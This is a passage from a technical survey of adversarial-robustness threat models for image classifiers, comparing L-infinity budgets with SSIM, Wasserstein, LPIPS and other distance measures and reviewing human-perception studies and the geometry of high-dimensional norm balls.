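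Most of this evidence comes from MNIST, the only image dataset on which models in 2020 were robust to large changes. On colour images the budgets are much smaller, but Tramèr and colleagues point to defences that aimed for robustness to changes of 32/255 on CIFAR-10. Earlier work had shown that changes of that size can turn an image of one CIFAR-10 class into an image of another.

### What the largest pixel change leaves out

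The L-infinity norm ignores how the changes are arranged and what the picture looked like before.

Suppose part of a grey photograph shows clear sky, where every pixel has the value 150 on a scale from 0 to 255. Adding 8 to every pixel leaves the sky smooth and slightly brighter, which few people would notice without the original beside it. Adding 8 to the left half and subtracting 8 from the right half creates a visible vertical edge where values of 158 and 142 meet. Both changes have an L-infinity norm of 8/255, and their L0, L1 and L2 norms are also equal, because both move the same pixels by the same amount. Only the signs differ, and none of these norms depends on sign.

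How visible a change is depends on the background as much as the pattern. The same change of plus and minus 8 would be hard to find on gravel, where neighbouring pixels might already differ by 50 steps. Similarly, Borji (2022) points out in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that noise is easier to notice in sketches because they have no texture to hide it. Borji also objects that a norm treats all pixels alike, although people rely more on edges and on the parts of a scene that stand out. Removing a few important edges can change what a person sees even when the norm of the change is small.

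An attack can take advantage of these differences. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) informally examined photographs altered by their attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They found that it had broken up the edges of objects, strengthened other edges, altered textures and exploited dark regions, where a small change can look larger. Adding 8 to a stored pixel value of 10 nearly doubles it, while adding 8 to a value of 200 increases it by 4%.

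A regular pattern can also change what an image appears to show. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of size 16/255 that makes a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, which is another ImageNet category. Random noise of the same size means nothing to a viewer. Changes of similar L2 norm can differ in the same way. Jacobsen and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis ball and a strawberry altered in two ways. One change is nearly imperceptible and has an L2 norm of 24.3, while the other removes the tennis ball and has a norm of only 23.2.

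*VeilLens* (2026), a study of privacy protection for photographs, compares two existing methods, GeoShield and MM-PGD, which both alter street scenes by up to the customary budget of 8/255. GeoShield's LPIPS, a distance between images computed from a neural network's internal features, was 7.7 times that of MM-PGD. *VeilLens* attributes the gap to the share of pixels changed, which was 99.3% for GeoShield and 61.3% for MM-PGD. That is only 1.6 times as many pixels, so the position and pattern of the changes probably matter as well.

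### People's answers on attacked images

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether perturbations designed for networks also affect people. They attacked ten networks at once, giving each an added first layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The perturbations were 32/255 in size, large enough for viewers to notice. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, then a rapid series of high-contrast patterns, and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

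To test whether the perturbations simply made the pictures harder to read, the researchers used the same perturbations upside down as a control. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but borderline for spiders and snakes. In a further test, neither answer was correct. For example, an aeroplane might appear in a session about cats and dogs. A perturbation of 40/255 still influenced which wrong answer people chose.

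Borji objects that the effect was small, that other distortions such as blur might explain it, and that fooling people is less surprising when the change is visible. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) reports that people and networks agreed only weakly about adversarial images, and that agreement varied between participants and images. It fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the available answers.

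Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, answered some of these doubts with smaller changes and no time limit. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side. For example, the attack had pushed networks towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other, although the photograph showed neither. The experimenters sometimes asked which version looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. Because the pair was the same for both questions, a general preference for the cleaner image could not explain answers that changed with the question.

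At a budget of 2/255, the 389 participants chose the version that the attack predicted on 52% of trials, slightly more often than chance, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to make the images. The bias grew as the budget rose to 16/255. But when people were asked to name the object in a single altered image, they made few errors even at that budget. Small perturbations can therefore influence a close comparison without changing what people say the picture shows.

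Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They then showed people attacked images that had fooled the network. From this small study, they estimated that people would reach only about 90% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, because the remaining tenth no longer fit their original labels. Their projections for larger networks and more training data also levelled off near 90%.

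The estimate is rough. Participants in the studies by Sharif and colleagues mislabelled 7% to 9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so a 10% error rate on attacked images is hard to interpret without a matching figure for clean ones. The share of balls that contain an image that people mislabel could also be higher than 10%, because AutoAttack searched for images that fool one network, and a search for images that fool people might find more.

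If the estimate is about right, a network that always agreed with people would score about 90% on this benchmark, so 100% is the wrong target. A network that scored 97% would do so partly by keeping the original label on images where people no longer would. The best model in Bunzel's comparison reached 75.28%, so the benchmark can still distinguish good models from better ones.

People made few errors at 16/255 in Veerabadran's study, but about 10% at half that budget in Bartoldson's. Two differences probably explain much of this gap. The photographs in Veerabadran's naming task were far larger than CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels, so people had more detail to work with. Bartoldson and colleagues also attacked a robust network, and they cite earlier experiments in which images made against robust networks misled people more easily. The budget at which people's labels begin to change therefore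 depends on the pictures and on the model under attack, so a single ε can't be safe for every dataset.

### How visible the customary budgets are

Two studies from 2026 measured visibility in settings where an attacker might want to go unnoticed. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked four models that answer questions about pictures. The attack changed only how confident each model appeared to be, not its answers. The researchers compared the attacked images, at 8/255, with the same kind of picture after two ordinary operations.

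| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS (lower is more similar) | Mean SSIM (higher is more similar) |
|---|---|---|
| light JPEG compression | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| cropping two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

By LPIPS, the attack changed the pictures about eleven times as much as light compression and slightly less than the small crop. Values varied widely around these averages, reaching 0.385 for single images. Khanmohammadi and colleagues report that a minority of the changes are perceptible on close inspection, and they don't claim that the changes are invisible. Their figures support calling 8/255 minor, but not the common description of it as imperceptible. The two measures also differ on the crop, whose distance from the original is close to the attack's by LPIPS but much larger by SSIM.

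In the other study, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who controls a ballot printer and adds faint noise to an empty bubble so that a classifier reads it as a vote. A voter who noticed the noise might report it, so six US election-security experts looked at printed examples and decided by majority vote how large each kind of change could be before it became visible.

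| Limit on the change | Largest setting judged imperceptible | Next setting tested |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| L1 | 20 | 200 |
| L2 | 2 | 3 |
| L0 | 1 pixel | 10 pixels |
| L-infinity, with at most 20 pixels changed | 64/255 | 255/255 |

The L-infinity limit is twice the CIFAR-10 budget, even though a ballot bubble has little texture to hide noise. Printing may have softened the pattern. The settings were also far apart, so the true L1 threshold, for example, could be anywhere between 20 and 200.

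The panel's choices also show that the pattern of a change affects whether people notice it. Changing ten pixels gives an L1 norm of at most 10, because no pixel value can move by more than 1. The experts apparently found such changes visible, yet they accepted the output of an L1 attack with a budget of 20. They also accepted twenty changed pixels when each could move by at most a quarter of the range. A few strong dots on white paper stand out more than a larger total change spread thinly. The limits therefore describe the images these attacks produced and don't guarantee that every image in a ball of that size would go unnoticed.

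A better distance would help, but a perfect one is practically out of reach. Tramèr and colleagues considered a distance under which any image is closer to images with the same true label than to images with a different one, and proved that building it is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one could keep a labelled example of each class and give each new image the label of the nearest example, which would always be correct. A threat model may need less, because it only has to describe a safe region around each original image, not compare every pair of images.

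## Other ways to bound a change to an image

A replacement for the L-infinity ball should describe a better set of images, but an attack must also be able to search that set. The L-infinity ball is easy to search because the best step and the projection back onto the ball both have simple formulas. The alternatives differ in how easy they are to search.

### Caps, mixtures and norms in between

An L1 budget lets an attacker concentrate the whole change in a few pixels, but a cap on the change to each pixel would prevent this. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) combined L1 budgets of 4 for CIFAR images and 20 for ImageNet with caps on each pixel value's change, ranging from 64/255 down to 2/255. With a budget of 20 and a cap of 4/255, an attack that uses the full budget must change at least 1,275 pixel values, which is still under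 1% of the values in a 224 by 224 image.

An attack can project exactly onto this set. The projection shrinks every entry of δ towards zero by the same amount λ, then reduces any entry that still exceeds the cap to the cap. A one-dimensional search finds the λ that brings the total within the budget. Suppose the cap is 0.2, the budget is 0.4 and the changes before projection are (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). With λ = 0.05, the result is (0.2, 0.15, 0.05), which adds up to exactly 0.4.

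Shirian and colleagues ran three existing L1 attacks on six ordinary networks. In all 18 combinations of attack and network, some cap of 32/255 or less on the change to each pixel preserved at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success rate. At the tightest such cap, the largest pixel change fell by a median of 80%. On ImageNet, they also measured LPIPS, a perceptual distance between images, for attacks on a ResNet-50 classifier.

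| Attack | Cap | Success without the cap | Success with the cap | Fall in median LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 68% |
| FMN-L1 | 8/255 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 38% |

The attack has to apply the cap during its search. When Shirian and colleagues instead clipped finished perturbations to 16/255 on CIFAR-10, APGD-L1 succeeded on 46.7% of images, compared with 92.2% when it searched under the cap. For FMN-L1, the success rates were 3.8% and 91.9%, respectively.

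Against a vision transformer, APGD-L1 succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Every change allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed some adversarial examples. The caps worked less well on adversarially trained models. For two models trained against L-infinity changes, no cap preserved 95% of APGD-L1's success, probably because the training had already removed most of the errors that small, spread-out changes can cause.

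Another compromise is a single norm with p between 1 and 2. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, compared such norms on nine networks and four datasets. For each norm they chose the budget that cut accuracy to a third of its value on clean images, so that all the attacks were equally effective. They measured how concentrated each perturbation was in a few pixels (sparsity) and how little it changed when blurred or otherwise smoothed (smoothness).

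Sparsity peaked near p = 1.3 and smoothness levelled off near 1.4, so values from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best balance. The best values clustered around 1.3 for convolutional networks and were usually 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers. The surprising drop in sparsity at p = 1 is partly an artefact, because Duhme and colleagues had to use a different attack algorithm there. Sparsity and smoothness may each make a change harder to see, but they chose to weight the two equally and didn't test the images on people, so the study doesn't establish that p = 1.4 matches human vision better than p = 2.

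### Structural similarity

The usual formula for SSIM between two grey images x and y is

SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (2cov + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂).

Here μ is the mean pixel value, σ² is the variance, and cov is the covariance between the images. For pixels between 0 and 1, the constants are C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009.

The formula gives different scores to the two changes to the clear sky that had identical norms. Adding 8 to every pixel of a flat patch at 150 gives an SSIM of 0.999. Adding 8 to one half and subtracting 8 from the other keeps the mean the same but adds variance to a patch that had none, so SSIM drops to 0.48. Adding an unrelated pattern of plus and minus 8 to gravel with a standard deviation of 50 steps gives 0.99, because the second fraction already includes the gravel's large variance.

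Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, used SSIM to limit how far an attack can change an image. The images above a given SSIM do not form a convex set, so a straight line between two allowed images can leave the set, and there is no simple way to project an image back onto it. SSIM is the product of two fractions, and they bounded each one separately, which is easier. They added a penalty to the loss for each broken limit. The algorithm raises a penalty's weight while its limit is broken and lowers it otherwise. The algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best attack.

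On an MNIST network trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, PGD with the same limit succeeded on 7% of images. The SSIM attack, which did not have that limit, succeeded on nearly all of them, and on more than 80% while keeping SSIM at 0.8 or higher.

The right SSIM threshold is unclear. Hameed and György found that an SSIM of about 0.7 was enough to keep CIFAR-10 classes recognisable, but some changes were still visible at 0.95 and above. A limit meant to preserve the label would therefore be much looser than one meant to hide the attack. SSIM also handles rotations and shifts badly, because it compares pixels at matching positions.

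### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance measures how much brightness an attacker must move between pixels, and how far, to turn an image x into another image y. In a transport plan Π, Πᵢⱼ is the amount of brightness moved from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between those pixels. The Wasserstein distance is the minimum of Σ ΠᵢⱼCᵢⱼ over all plans that turn x into y. Both images must have the same total brightness, so one usually scales each total to 1 first.

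In the row (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) from the earlier example, shifting the bar one place to the right moves all the brightness by one pixel, which gives a Wasserstein distance of 1. Shifting it two places gives a distance of 2, although the L-infinity distance is 1 in both cases. Greying the whole row slightly is a small change under L-infinity but a larger one under the Wasserstein distance, because some brightness has to move to the far pixels.

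Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, built an attack that takes gradient steps and projects back into a Wasserstein ball after each one. An exact projection has to optimise how much brightness moves between every pair of pixels, which is too slow to repeat at each step. They added an entropy term to smooth the problem, then solved it by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of the transport plan (Sinkhorn iteration). They also let brightness move only within a 5 by 5 pixel window.

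Even so, projecting a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images took 30 to 40 iterations of about 0.02 seconds each. Over a 400-step attack, this adds up to four or five minutes, whereas clipping takes almost no time.

At a radius of 0.1, equivalent to moving a tenth of the brightness by one pixel, the attack cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Adversarial training against the attack raised accuracy under attack to 76%, with 80.7% on clean images. A network with certified robustness to L-infinity changes of 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61%, so some robustness carried over between two very different sets of allowed changes.

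The 76% figure is probably too high. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that the approximate projection stops well inside the ball, which makes the attack substantially weaker than it could be. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) gives some support for using Wasserstein distance, finding that it grows roughly in proportion to the strength of common real-world changes, while L2 distance does not.

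Robustness within a Wasserstein ball is also hard to certify. Many certification methods begin with the lowest and highest value each pixel can take. A small Wasserstein budget can empty any one pixel into its neighbours or fill it from them, so these intervals cover almost the full range of pixel values and the proof fails. Wong and colleagues concluded that certifying robustness in this ball would need new techniques.

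### LPIPS and the neural perceptual threat model

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images using a neural network's internal activations. Each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the image. LPIPS rescales each list to Euclidean norm 1, divides it by the square root of the number of positions in the layer, and joins the results from all layers into one vector φ(x). The distance is d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂. Some versions also weight the activations to fit human judgements.

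In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) proposed the neural perceptual threat model, which allows every image within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. This single limit could in principle cover small pixel changes, slight warping and recolouring.

They first checked the LPIPS distance against human judgement. Online participants saw an original and an altered image for one second each, with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths. When averaged over each attack setting, LPIPS computed with the AlexNet network had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. This supports using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, but averages can hide large errors on single images.

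The sign of the gradient is no longer the best step, because pixel changes of the same size can change φ a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another. Laidlaw and colleagues approximated φ near the current image by its Jacobian J, a matrix of the rates at which each activation changes with each pixel value. The best step δ then maximises the rise in loss subject to ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ η, where η is the step size, and points along (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, where g is the input gradient. JᵀJ is far too large to invert directly, so their first attack, Perceptual PGD, finds an approximate solution by an iterative method. If the resulting image is outside the allowed set, the attack uses another approximation to bring it back.

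Their second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It maximises

loss(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε).

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with the distance beyond it. The attack tries different values of λ and finishes with a projection. A faster version for training skips both steps, so some of its images exceed the limit. Such images are acceptable for training a model but not for measuring its robustness.

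An experiment on CIFAR-10 compared adversarial training against LPIPS-limited changes with training on the attacks used in the test. One of the perceptually trained models computed LPIPS from its own activations, and another used AlexNet's.

| Training method | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 1 | Warping | Recolouring | All four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
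| worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| perceptual, own activations | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
| perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

The last column counts an image only if the model withstands every attack on it. The perceptual models scored highest in this column without training on any of the four attacks, and their training took about a quarter as long as training on the worst attack. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best perceptual model kept 32.5% accuracy against five attacks together, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L-infinity training.

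The AlexNet version was more broadly robust, but it was about 15 points less accurate on clean images than the L-infinity model and 20 points less accurate under the L-infinity attack. No model was robust to the full perceptual threat model. Under LPA, the best CIFAR-10 model had 9.8% accuracy and the best ImageNet model had 2.4%.

### When the distance is itself a network

One objection to LPIPS is that it uses a neural network, which small changes can fool. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this with sets of a reference image and two distorted copies. They kept 12,227 sets in which every human judge had picked the same copy as closer to the reference, then attacked that copy until the metric ranked it as the farther one.

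The table covers only sets on which the metric initially matched people's judgments. PGD could change each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly under 4/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other attack changed a single pixel.

| Metric | Rankings reversed by PGD | Rankings reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 78% | 82% |
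| DISTS, another network-based metric | 21% | 67% |

LPIPS matched people's judgments more often than L2 did before the attack, but it was much easier to fool. Ghildyal and Liu looked at the images and judged the changes imperceptible, but did not run a new study of viewers.

These attacks produced a large distance under the metric while leaving the image nearly unchanged. A threat model based on such a metric excludes some harmless changes, so a classifier could appear more robust than it is. It would be worse if an attack could change what people see while keeping LPIPS small, because the allowed set would then contain images with a different true label. Ghildyal and Liu didn't test that direction. Participants in Laidlaw's study judged images from the two perceptual attacks, and the correlation persisted, but those attacks searched for classifier errors, not for the most visible change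 possible.

### Directions towards other classes

All the measures so far quantify how different two images are. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, instead measured how far a change moves an image towards another class. Their measure is anisotropic, meaning it depends on the direction of a change as well as its size.

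For an image x, they take training images x̃ from other classes and call the direction u from x to each one unsafe. The threat of a change δ is

d(x, δ) = max over u of max(⟨δ, u⟩, 0) / (½‖x̃ − x‖₂),

where ⟨δ, u⟩ is the distance that δ moves along u. Suppose there is only one such image, at an L2 distance of 4. A change of length 1 straight towards it has a threat of 0.5, and a change of length 2, which goes halfway, has a threat of 1. A change in the opposite direction has a threat of zero.

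In one example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip all had an L-infinity size of 240/255. Their threat was 0.38 for a change in colour saturation, 0.82 for noise, 1.30 for motion blur, and 3.16 for a change that turned the picture into another class. This ordering is much more sensible than the norm, which rates all four changes as equal. But a threshold of 1 would exclude the blurred image, in which the fruit is still recognisable.

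The allowed set is convex because each unsafe direction contributes one flat boundary. An attack can return to the set quickly by shrinking δ, or exactly by a slower iterative projection. The measure also needs no pretrained network. In a test with 150 ordinary corruptions, such as blur, fog and compression, it could admit most of them while excluding the difference between two photographs of different classes. DreamSim, a network-based distance tuned to human judgements, could also do this, but L-infinity could not. But replacing one photograph with another is a very large change, so the test provides little evidence about subtle changes of label.

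Muthukumar and colleagues proved that if the measure uses the true boundaries between classes, the threat between any two images with different labels is at least 1. The practical version relies on training images instead, 50 from each other class, which give 49,950 directions for an ImageNet photograph. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 dimensions, so changes of any size have zero threat within a subspace of at least 100,578 dimensions. If the chosen training images don't reflect some way of turning one object into another, the measure can miss it.

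Muthukumar and colleagues therefore tested published models with both the new limit and an L-infinity limit, each set at 16/255. Accuracy rose from 25% under L-infinity alone to 32% for the best model, and from 4% to 17% for another. They ran AutoAttack under the L-infinity limit and then projected the finished images onto the smaller set allowed by both limits. The higher accuracies may partly reflect this method, because imposing a limit after the search made attacks far weaker in Shirian and colleagues' clipping experiment. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that an attack adapted to the new set would often give lower accuracy.

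### Suites of unforeseen attacks

Another approach is to test a model against many kinds of change that its developers did not train on, instead of using a single distance. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) assembled six: L1 changes, elastic warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, fog, snow, and a striped texture called Gabor noise. The attacker controls the settings of each effect. In the snow attack, for example, the attacker uses gradient steps to adjust the brightness and direction of the flakes, and a separate limit controls the strength.

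Accuracy under snow and accuracy under warping aren't directly comparable, because one attack may be stronger. For each attack, Kang and colleagues added up a model's accuracy at six strengths, divided the sum by the best total that adversarial training against that attack had achieved, and multiplied by 100. The final score is the average over the six attacks. They tested models on 100 ImageNet classes.

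| L-infinity training budget, in byte steps | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity | Average score on the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

L-infinity training with a small budget improved robustness to every attack, but beyond a budget of about 8 it raised the L-infinity score and lowered the others. Testing only under the training norm would not have shown the drop in the other scores. The best L2-trained model reached an average of 50.7.

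Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2024) expanded the approach with eighteen new attacks in *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*. They found that existing robustness measures did not capture performance on this larger suite, and that alternative training strategies beat the standard robustness techniques. A suite like this can reveal weaknesses, but it doesn't define one set of allowed images that someone could search more thoroughly or certify. It also stops measuring unforeseen robustness once developers train on its attacks, so Kang and colleagues advised against training on them.

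### The price of a better distance

A model can look more robust on a set that is harder to search, because an attack that only approximates the step or projection misses more adversarial examples. This happened with the Wasserstein projection. A high score on a more realistic set may therefore be less reliable than a lower score inside the infinity-norm ball. The L1 budget with a cap avoids much of this problem because its projection is exact, but it still measures change pixel by pixel, so it would exclude a slightly rotated photograph.

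A budget of 8/255 on raw pixels means the same thing in every study, but two groups can report the same number under one of these other limits and have tested different sets of images. An LPIPS limit of 0.5 depends on which network computes the distance, and if a model uses its own activations, the allowed set changes as the model trains. The anisotropic measure depends on the training images, and a Wasserstein radius depends on the penalty assigned to moving intensity from one pixel to another.

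## The shape of the ball in high dimensions and why random sampling fails

The infinity-norm ball is easier to search than these alternatives, but it is still too large to check every point. At 8/255, each pixel value of a CIFAR-10 image can take 17 whole-number values, or fewer if the original is near black or white. An image has 3,072 pixel values, so the ball holds up to 17^3072 possible 8-bit images, or about 10^3780. A computer checking 10^18 images per second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

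Still, only about one in 10^3618 of the possible 8-bit images of this size lies inside the ball.

### Corners and typical points

At a corner of the ball, every pixel value has changed by exactly +ε or −ε, so a ball in d dimensions has 2^d corners. Each corner is at L2 distance ε√d from the original image.

A random point in the L∞ ball is much closer to the centre, in L2 distance, than a corner is. If each entry of δ is drawn uniformly from [−ε, ε], the square of each entry averages ε²/3, so the L2 norm of δ is about ε√(d/3), compared with ε√d at a corner.

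| | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | ImageNet at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values (d) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Corners | about 10^925 | about 10^45,313 |
| L2 distance from the centre to a corner | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| L2 distance from the centre to a typical random point | 1.00 | 3.51 |

Random points in a square often land near the centre or a corner. In 3,072 dimensions they almost never do, because the squares of so many independent entries average out. Nearly all random points in the CIFAR-10 ball have an L2 norm within 3% of 1.00. They are also about 1.00 from their nearest corner, because the gap between each entry and the nearer end of its range has the same mean square as the entry itself, ε²/3.

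### Why balls of different norms barely overlap

A square and a circle with equal area and the same centre share about 91% of that area, but the corresponding balls in 3,072 dimensions share almost none of their volume. An L2 ball with the same volume as the L-infinity ball at 8/255 has a radius of about 0.84. A random point in the L-infinity ball has an L2 norm of about 1.00, so it lies outside the L2 ball. A random point in the L2 ball usually lies outside the L-infinity ball too, because about 120 of its 3,072 entries are larger than 8/255 in absolute value.

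Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, proved that when an L∞ ball (a cube) and an L2 ball have the same centre and volume, the fraction of that volume they share approaches zero as the dimension d grows. If the L∞ ball has radius ε, the radius of the L2 ball approaches 0.48ε√d, while the L2 norm of a random point in the cube stays near 0.58ε√d. The gap between these values grows with √d but the random variation in the norm doesn't, so a shrinking fraction of the cube lies inside the L2 ball. For CIFAR-10, the inequality in their proof limits the overlap to about 10^-13 of the volume. They also tabulate far smaller values, which don't follow from that inequality.

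Araujo and colleagues conclude that a defence against every L-infinity change is unlikely to work against L2 changes. But the theorem is about volume, and adversarial examples aren't spread evenly through the ball. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, a minimum-norm L2 attack found most of its adversarial examples inside both balls. After L-infinity adversarial training, most were outside the L-infinity ball but no farther away in L2 distance.

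Their accuracy figures also show that much more robustness carries over between norms than volume alone would suggest. With budgets of about 0.03 in L-infinity and 0.8 in L2, chosen to give equal volumes, an undefended network had zero accuracy under either attack. The network trained against L-infinity changes kept 43% accuracy under the L-infinity attack and 37% under the L2 attack. The network trained against L2 changes kept 37% under the L-infinity attack and 52% under the L2 attack.

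### Training in one norm and attacking in another

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained networks against one kind of change and attacked them with others. On MNIST, they limited the changes to 0.3 in the L-infinity norm, 10 in L1 and 2 in L2. They also trained a network on whichever of the three attacks raised the loss most for each image.

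| MNIST network | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | L2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| undefended | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| trained against L-infinity | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| trained against L1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| trained against L2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| trained against the strongest of the three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

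L-infinity training gave almost no protection against the other norms. Tramèr and Boneh found that the network's first layer had learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold of about ε. An L-infinity attack can't raise black pixels above that threshold, but an L1 or L2 attack can, by concentrating its perturbation on a few of them.

The norms conflicted less on CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity and about 7.8 for L1. The network trained against L-infinity changes had 71.0% accuracy under the L-infinity attack but only 16.4% under the L1 attack. The network trained against L1 changes did much better across norms, with 66.2% under L1 and 53.4% under L-infinity. A network trained on the stronger attack for each image had 61.1% accuracy against both attacks together.

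Tramèr and Boneh also proved that a conflict between norms can be unavoidable. In their artificial task, the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and d weak features each have an average value of η times the label, where η is small, with noise of standard deviation 1. With d = 3,072 and η = 0.036, the sum of the weak features averages about 111 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of about 55, so its sign is correct about 98% of the time.

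An L-infinity change of 2η = 0.072 hardly affects the strong feature, but it shifts every weak feature and reverses the sign of their sum's mean. An L1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature but moves the sum by at most 2. A classifier can therefore resist the L-infinity attack by relying on the strong feature, or the L1 attack by relying on the weak ones. No classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks, the same error it would get by always giving the same answer. Real images need not behave like this, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest only a partial conflict on that dataset.

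### A random corner against the best corner

Suppose an attacker wants to raise a score, such as the logit of a wrong class minus that of the correct class, and that the score is linear across the ball, with gradient g. Adding δ to the image then changes the score by the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all pixel values.

The best change is the corner where every δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ. Each pixel value then adds ε|gᵢ|, for a total gain of ε‖g‖₁.

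At a random corner, each pixel value is equally likely to add or subtract ε|gᵢ|, so the expected gain is zero. The signs are independent, so the variances add up to ε²‖g‖₂², and the standard deviation is ε‖g‖₂.

With four pixel values and g = (3, −1, 2, 2), the best corner gains 8ε, and the standard deviation of the gain over random corners is about 4.2ε. The best corner is only 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting it.

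The best corner is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ standard deviations above the average. This ratio is 1 if the score depends on a single pixel value and √d if all the gradient entries have the same size. If the entries look like draws from a zero-mean Gaussian with standard deviation s, their absolute values average s√(2/π). Then ‖g‖₁ is about ds√(2/π), ‖g‖₂ is about s√d, and the ratio is about √(2d/π), which is 44 for CIFAR-10 and 310 for ImageNet.

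By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a random corner gains at least t standard deviations is at most exp(−t²/2). Half of the best gain on CIFAR-10 is about 22 standard deviations, so the chance of reaching it is below about 10^-106.

Drawing more samples helps little. The best of a million random corners typically gains about 4.9 standard deviations, or 11% of the best possible gain. A billion samples raise this to about 14%. On ImageNet, a million samples reach less than 2%. Points drawn from the whole ball do worse than corners because the standard deviation of their gain is √3 times smaller.

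Near an ordinary image, a neural network's boundary between two labels is often nearly flat, so the same reasoning applies as for a linear classifier. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) compares the smallest adversarial change with the amount of random noise that changes the label in a small share of draws. For L-infinity noise on a linear classifier, it proves that the ratio of the random noise to the adversarial change is ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂, up to constant factors.

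Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant on a linear MNIST classifier and used it to predict the behaviour of VGG-19, a deep network for ImageNet. The prediction closely matched their measurements. By their formula, random noise on a 224 by 224 image must be about 158 times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the label in 1.5% of draws. They also used the formula to explain why reducing photographs to 3 bits leaves most predicted labels unchanged despite the obvious loss of quality, since rounding errors behave much like random noise.

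*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* reports that, for a linear classifier with 2,500 input dimensions, random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter the label in 1% of draws.

### Training and testing on random noise

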